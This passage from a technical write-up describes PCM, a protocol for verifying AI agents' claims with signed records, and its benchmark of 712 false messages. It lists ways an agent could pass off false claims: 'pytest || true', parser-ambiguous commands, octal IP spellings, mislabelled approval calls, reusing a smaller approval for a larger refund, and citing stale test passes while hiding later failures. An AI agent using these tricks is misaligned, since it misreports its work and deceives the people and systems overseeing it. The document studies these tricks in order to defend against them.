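|---|---|
| These tests passed | A T2 result showing that this exact command succeeded |
| This person approved this call | The signer's records of the call, the question and the answer |
| The agent reached this host | A network monitor's record of a connection, or a T2 result of a successful web request |
| The agent wrote this file | A T2 result showing that a program wrote these exact contents to this path |

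B marks a claim **proven** if a record written by someone other than the agent establishes it. B marks it **unproven** if there is no evidence, if the evidence is only T1, or if B can't tell whether a record matches. B marks it **failed** if the evidence is invalid or contradicts the claim, or if the claim itself is unacceptable. B rejects a message if any claim fails. If none fail but some are unproven, B can accept the message but should treat the unproven claims as the agent's word.

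The command `pytest || true` runs a set of tests and reports success whether or not they pass. A claim that "`pytest || true` passed" fails even if an executor did run the command. It also fails if the agent provides no evidence, so the agent can't get the better result of "unproven" by leaving the evidence out.

The four claims cover events but not the values that tools return. PCM can prove that A connected to `api.example.com`, but not that the server returned a price of $120 for order 81. To rely on that price, B would have to look it up or get it signed by the company that holds the order.

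### Showing some records and hiding others

B needs to see the evidence for a claim, but A's other tool calls may involve private data. The log therefore doesn't store the arguments of a call in readable form. For each call, the signer picks a random secret called a salt and stores a commitment:

commitment = HMAC(salt, H(tool, arguments))

Here H is a hash function and HMAC is a MAC built from one. To reveal a call, A sends B the salt and the arguments, and B recomputes the commitment. A can't substitute different arguments, and B learns nothing about the arguments of calls that A keeps hidden. B still sees other details of every record it receives, such as the time and the tool's name.

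This is called selective disclosure. The draft receipt format in *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) is simpler. It records the tool, the decision and the time but leaves out the raw request. That reveals less, but B can't tell from such a receipt which order or amount somebody approved.

### What Alice approved

Agents choose the identifiers of their own tool calls. An agent could ask to read a harmless file, name that call `refund-81-approved`, and get Alice to approve it. An early draft of proof-carrying messages (PCM) checked only that Alice had approved a call with that name, so it would have accepted her approval of the file read as proof that she had approved the refund.

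PCM now requires three linked records: Alice's answer, the question the signer asked her, and the call the question was about. The call's record contains the tool's name, so B can see that Alice approved reading a file.

Even a correctly linked approval may be for a different request. In Ghosh's tests, Alice approved a $5 refund and the agent asked for $50. The software gave the receiver what she had approved but left it to compare that with the request. A receiver that checked only the verdict accepted the $50 request. Similarly, the 2011 shops received the amount paid but didn't compare it with the price.

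When a claim states that the approval "covers" the request, the protocol now compares the two itself. The check passes if Alice approved the grant that comes with the message and the request is within its limits, or if she approved a call with the same tool and exactly the same arguments as the request.

Policies can also change after a decision. *CATP* (2026) is a design for authorization receipts in which each receipt includes the hash of the policy that applied at the time of the decision. Editing the current policy file therefore doesn't change what the receipt shows.

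### Grants that can only narrow

If Alice had let A pass its permission on, A could ask the signer for a second grant that lets agent C request refunds of up to $100 on order 81 for half an hour. The signer would refuse a grant that allowed $300, left out the order number or lasted longer than A's own. B would check the whole chain again when it received a request from C.

A macaroon's holder can add restrictions without asking anyone, but in PCM no agent holds a key, so the signer has to issue every grant. The chain must also start with approval from a person, not from the agent itself or another agent.

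The signer and B compare restrictions using a fixed table. For example, "at most $100" and "exactly $120" both satisfy a limit of $200. The table is deliberately simple, so PCM sometimes refuses a valid grant. "At least 81 and at most 81" means the same as "exactly 81", but PCM doesn't accept it as a replacement. Ghosh chose a simple table over a more flexible system so that every receiver would reach the same answer.

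Alice can't withdraw a grant, which is why the signer limits the first grant in a chain to 24 hours. Like PAuth's rules, a grant doesn't appear to limit how often an agent can use it. A could request a $120 refund on order 81 twice within the hour, in separate messages with different nonces, and B would need its own record of completed refunds to avoid paying twice.

### One text with two readings

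A proof can be wrong if two programs interpret the same text differently. Ghosh's tests found this with the internet address `0127.0.0.1`. Some software treats a number that starts with zero as octal (base 8) and reads this address as 87.0.0.1. The Mac used for the tests read it as 127.0.0.1, the computer's own address. An agent fetched a page from its own computer, but PCM's proof gave the address as 87.0.0.1.

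Two programs can also parse the same command differently. In `pytest -q tests/x.py#|| true`, one Python tool treats everything after the `#` as a comment, which leaves only the test run. The Unix shell treats the `#` as part of the file name and also runs `|| true`, so the command succeeds even when the tests fail.

PCM handles this by accepting only text that all the relevant programs read the same way. An IPv4 address must be written as four decimal numbers without leading zeros. A test command must begin with one of 42 listed phrases, such as `pytest` or `go test`, and can't contain characters that programs might interpret differently. If an ambiguous address appears in a log record, PCM treats the claim as unproven rather than failed, because an honest agent may have contacted that address.

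Disagreements between receivers are also a security problem, since an attacker could look for the most lenient receiver. Ghosh wrote two separate verification programs and 187 test cases to check that they agree. The programs initially disagreed on five messages, all because of the number `1e400`, which one program read as infinity and the other treated as an error. Both programs now reject it.

The strict rules also affect honest agents. Of 35 true messages with unusual spellings or number formats, PCM accepted 5 outright, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 18.

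### The proofs and the honest signer

Ghosh proves several properties of PCM on paper:

- **Origin:** if a message passes the signature check, the signer signed that exact message for the agent it names.
- **Evidence:** every record that passes the checks is really in the signer's log and belongs to the sending agent's session.
- **No self-attestation:** an agent's own reports can never make a claim proven.
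- **Approval:** if a claim that covers the request is proven, the named person approved either that request or a grant that allows it.
- **Authority:** no chain of grants allows more than a person approved.
- **Delivery:** a receiver accepts each message at most once.

Suppose A presents a false record of Alice's approval, and it passes B's check against the signed root hash. Either the root is false and A must have forged a signature, or the root is genuine but the record isn't in the log, and A must have found two inputs with the same hash. The evidence proof rules out both cases by assuming that neither is feasible.

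The delivery proof covers every way a receiver might lose its record of a message. The receiver keeps recent nonces and rejects any message that reuses one. If it discarded a nonce because of age, the message is outside the permitted time window. If it discarded a sender's nonces for lack of space, it rejects any message from that sender that isn't newer than those whose nonces it discarded. If it restarted without its records, it rejects messages signed before the restart. PCM has timestamps, nonces and named recipients, which the descriptions of PAuth's envelopes don't mention.

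All these proofs assume that the signer is honest, the executors report truthfully, the cryptography is sound, the clocks roughly agree, and all copies of a receiver share one record of nonces. An attacker who takes over the signer or steals its key can invent approvals, grants and test results, because a single key signs all of them. Outside witnesses can countersign the log, which makes a forged history easier to detect, but they don't countersign messages or grants.

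Ghosh recommends running the signer on a different computer from the agents, or at least under a different user account. A company using this setup internally then has to trust a small signing service instead of a model and everything it reads. When A and B belong to different companies, B has to decide whether to trust a signer that A's company may control. Hardware attestation might help, and *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes evidence that ties such an attestation to a hash of the action.

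### Testing PCM on 712 false messages

To test PCM, Ghosh ran real test suites, web requests, file changes and approvals, and produced 926 messages about them. Of these, 712 were false and fell into 16 classes. Some described events that never happened, and others used forged records, expired grants or misleading spellings. He labelled each message by what had really happened, without using any verifier's answer.

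PCM rejected 626 of the false messages and marked 76 as accepted but unproven. It accepted the other 10 (1.4%) outright. All 10 relied on stale evidence, meaning genuine records of things that had since changed.

PCM also accepted 69 of 83 honest messages outright. It accepted another 12 as unproven because the agents hadn't claimed that an approval covered the request. It wrongly rejected the remaining two, in which an agent had reached a web server but received a "page not found" error. The system records such a response as a failed request, so it couldn't prove the connection.

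Ghosh set four targets before running the tests, and PCM missed two. It accepted at least one false message, when the target was none, and it proved 97.4% of the honest claims that had independent evidence, when the target was at least 99%. It met the other two targets, which were that it never treat an agent's own report as proof and that its two verifiers always agree.

He also compared PCM with other protocols, including plain Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for messages between agents:

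| Protocol | Main purpose | False messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Carrying messages between agents | 712 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | Identifying agents | 712 |
| uAgents | Signing agents' messages | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | Signing web requests | 682 |
| SCITT receipts | Showing that a log contains a statement | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Authorizing purchases | 509 |
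| AP2 | Authorizing purchases | 504 |
| PCM | Proving agents' claims | 10 |

These numbers don't show that PCM is a better protocol in general. Ghosh designed both PCM and the benchmark, and he modelled the six deployed protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. Those protocols were also designed for other purposes. AP2, for example, uses payment mandates, which don't cover the tests, hosts and files that 450 of the false messages were about. AP2 rejected 208 of the other 262, but 63 of those rejections happened only because the test data lacked values that his model of AP2 needed. Without those 63 rejections, AP2 would have accepted 567 false messages.

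A signature on a message identifies the sender, and a log can show that a record exists, but neither connects the sender's claim to a record that supports it. In the comparison, a receiver that combined AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 would still have accepted 365 of the false messages.

PCM's score also benefits from repairs that Ghosh made during testing. In the first run, it accepted 23 of 687 false messages, including 7 with the misread internet address and 6 with approvals for something else. He fixed those problems, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. The new score doesn't show how PCM would do against attacks he hasn't thought of.

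### Stale evidence

Five of the ten accepted lies were about tests. In each, a test suite passed, then failed after someone changed the code, and the agent sent only the record of the pass. The other five were about files that the agent had written twice, and it cited only the first version.

The agent can do this because it chooses which records to disclose. PCM proves that an event happened but does not prove that nothing has happened since. The 1.4% figure is a poor measure of the danger because it depends on how many such messages the benchmark contains. PCM accepted all ten, and an attacker who knew of the weakness could use it every time.

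A receiver can reduce the risk in three ways:

- It can refuse evidence older than, say, five minutes. It should go by the oldest record, since an agent can always add newer ones.
- If it knows when the code last changed, it can refuse test results from before then.
- If it has the file, it can hash the contents and compare the result with the agent's claim.

An age limit works only if the date applies to the data itself, because a record created a minute ago may contain last month's balance. *Hearsay* therefore looks for such a date and doesn't count the time when the runtime created the record.

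Ghosh has designed a stronger remedy for a later version. When the signer signs a message, it would add the hash of the agent's most recent record. To prove that tests passed, the agent would have to disclose every record from the test run through that most recent one. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so the agent couldn't leave out a later failure. Disclosure would add about a kilobyte for each record after the test run.

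That design would still miss a failure in another agent's session. For tests, Ghosh also proposes that the executor fetch a fresh copy of the code, run the tests on it and record the exact version it used. A receiver could then compare that version with the code it is about to accept. The receiver would still have to decide whether to rely on the tests, because some test programs report success even when they have run no tests.
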